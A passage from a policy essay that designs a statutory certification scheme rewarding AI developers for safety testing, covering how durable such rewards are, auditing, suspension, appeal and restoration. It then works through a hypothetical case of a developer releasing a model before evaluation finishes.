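A developer deciding whether to spend three years improving its security has to guess whether the reward will still exist when it finishes. If there is a one-in-four chance each year that a new policy abolishes a $2 billion benefit for everyone, the benefit has a 42 per cent chance of lasting three years. It is then worth about $0.84 billion to the developer, and the incentive falls from $1.4 billion to $0.59 billion. The incentive would fall further if a new policy penalized developers for the safeguard, as the Pentagon's did with Anthropic.

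Rewards created by executive orders and temporary purchasing rules are the easiest to reverse. A statute lasts longer because both houses have to agree to repeal it, and a president who objects can veto the repeal. The statute should contain the duties and the rewards but leave the technical tests to an expert body, because Congress would update them too slowly. It should also leave out unrelated requirements, like the climate rules that were part of the reason Biden's order on federal sites was revoked.

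Private contracts do not expire when a president leaves office. Anthropic's agreement with Google runs to 2033, so a safety condition in it could outlast two presidential elections, though it would still be vulnerable to a change in Google's priorities. The EU's AI Act also offers some protection against changes in Washington, since developers must obey it to serve European customers.

Buyers can reduce the risk by promising that if the conditions change, a developer that met the old ones will keep its benefits for a year. Such a promise can't completely bind a determined government, so it also helps to have several independent parties that can each withhold part of the rewards. If the US government controls $1 billion of a $3 billion package, a hostile administration can directly remove only a third of it, although it could still frighten private customers.

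Developers may defend stable rules. Executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were asking for a formal framework by late June, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). A company that has paid to meet a standard also has a reason to oppose its repeal, because repeal would help competitors that have not paid.

### A scheme from standard to review

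The following scheme assumes that Congress passes a short law to create it:

1. **Standard.** An expert body publishes two levels. At the lower level, a developer tests every new frontier model, protects its weights, reports serious incidents, and waits up to 20 days for an evaluator to finish. At the upper level it waits up to 90 days.
2. **Auditor.** The body assigns auditors at random from an accredited pool and pays them from an industry levy. They audit each developer every year and confirm that testing is complete before each major release.
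3. **Benefits.** The lower level brings a defence against some lawsuits, exemption from some state laws, eligibility for federal contracts, and access to new cloud capacity. The upper level adds a tax credit and priority for federal building sites.
4. **Trigger.** Auditors report a suspected breach to an independent panel, which has 30 days to decide. If it finds a serious breach, the certificate lapses. Both legal protections end for later conduct, agencies place no new orders, and cloud companies supply no additional capacity. Existing services continue for six months. If the panel misses its deadline, the developer receives no new benefits until it decides.
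5. **Appeal.** The developer can demand a second audit by a different team, and an appeal panel rules within 45 days. The suspension continues meanwhile, but the levy compensates a developer that wins.
6. **Restoration.** The developer regains the benefits once an auditor confirms the correction and it has gone six months without another serious breach.
7. **Review.** The expert body updates the tests every year. Every two years it publishes all waivers and refusals, and recommends changes to the size of the rewards.

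No panel member should come from a developer or its suppliers, and members' terms should end in different years so that no president can replace them all at once. The law would require large cloud companies to apply the capacity rule, so they would not need an agreement among themselves. Benefits would stop by default if the panel's decision were late, because otherwise a developer would gain by obstructing the panel. This is harsh on an innocent developer, but compensation reduces the harm from a mistake.

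### A breach by a leading developer

Suppose a leading developer has a certificate at the lower level. A rival is about to launch a strong model, so the developer releases its own model after three days, before the evaluator has finished testing whether that model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Day | Who must act | What they must do | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The evaluator | Report the early release | The developer calls the model a minor update |
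| **1–30** | The panel | Decide whether the breach is serious | It has too few experts, or the developer withholds records |
| **30** | Courts and state officials | Apply ordinary liability and state law | Very little, because the protection ends automatically |
| **30** | Federal agencies | Place no new orders | Officials want the new model and ask for waivers |
| **30** | Cloud companies | Supply no additional capacity | They lose revenue and may own shares in the developer |
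| **31–75** | The appeal panel | Order a second audit and rule | The two teams disagree about the danger |
| **After the correction** | The auditor | Confirm it and monitor the next six months | Customers press for an early return |

The first step should be fairly reliable, because the release date is public and the evaluator knows whether it had finished by then. Disputes over what counts as a new model are likely, so the standard should settle the question in advance, perhaps by covering any release that scores above a set level on dangerous-capability tests.

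The scheme would most likely stall on day 30, with the agencies and the cloud companies. Officials would probably seek waivers for an unusually capable model, as the National Security Agency's use of Mythos suggests. Cloud companies might technically comply by relabelling new capacity as already promised. An inspector could check this against records of installed chips, but would need to be given access to them.

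These delays could make the incentive too weak to prevent an early release. Suppose the $2.5 billion in lower-level benefits consists of $1 billion in legal protections and $1.5 billion in contracts and capacity. Suppose also that the developer loses the legal protections after 80 per cent of breaches, but agencies and suppliers act on only 20 per cent. With q at 0.1, the total incentive is $0.85 billion instead of the planned $1.75 billion. Waiting 20 days costs the leader $1 billion, so it gains by releasing early even after it has paid for the tests. Agencies and suppliers would have to act on about 63 per cent of breaches to make the whole lower level worth its $1.5 billion cost.

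The law could instead put more of the reward into legal protections, which end without anyone having to turn away a customer. That would make the threat of losing the reward more believable, but it would leave people harmed by certified developers' models worse off.
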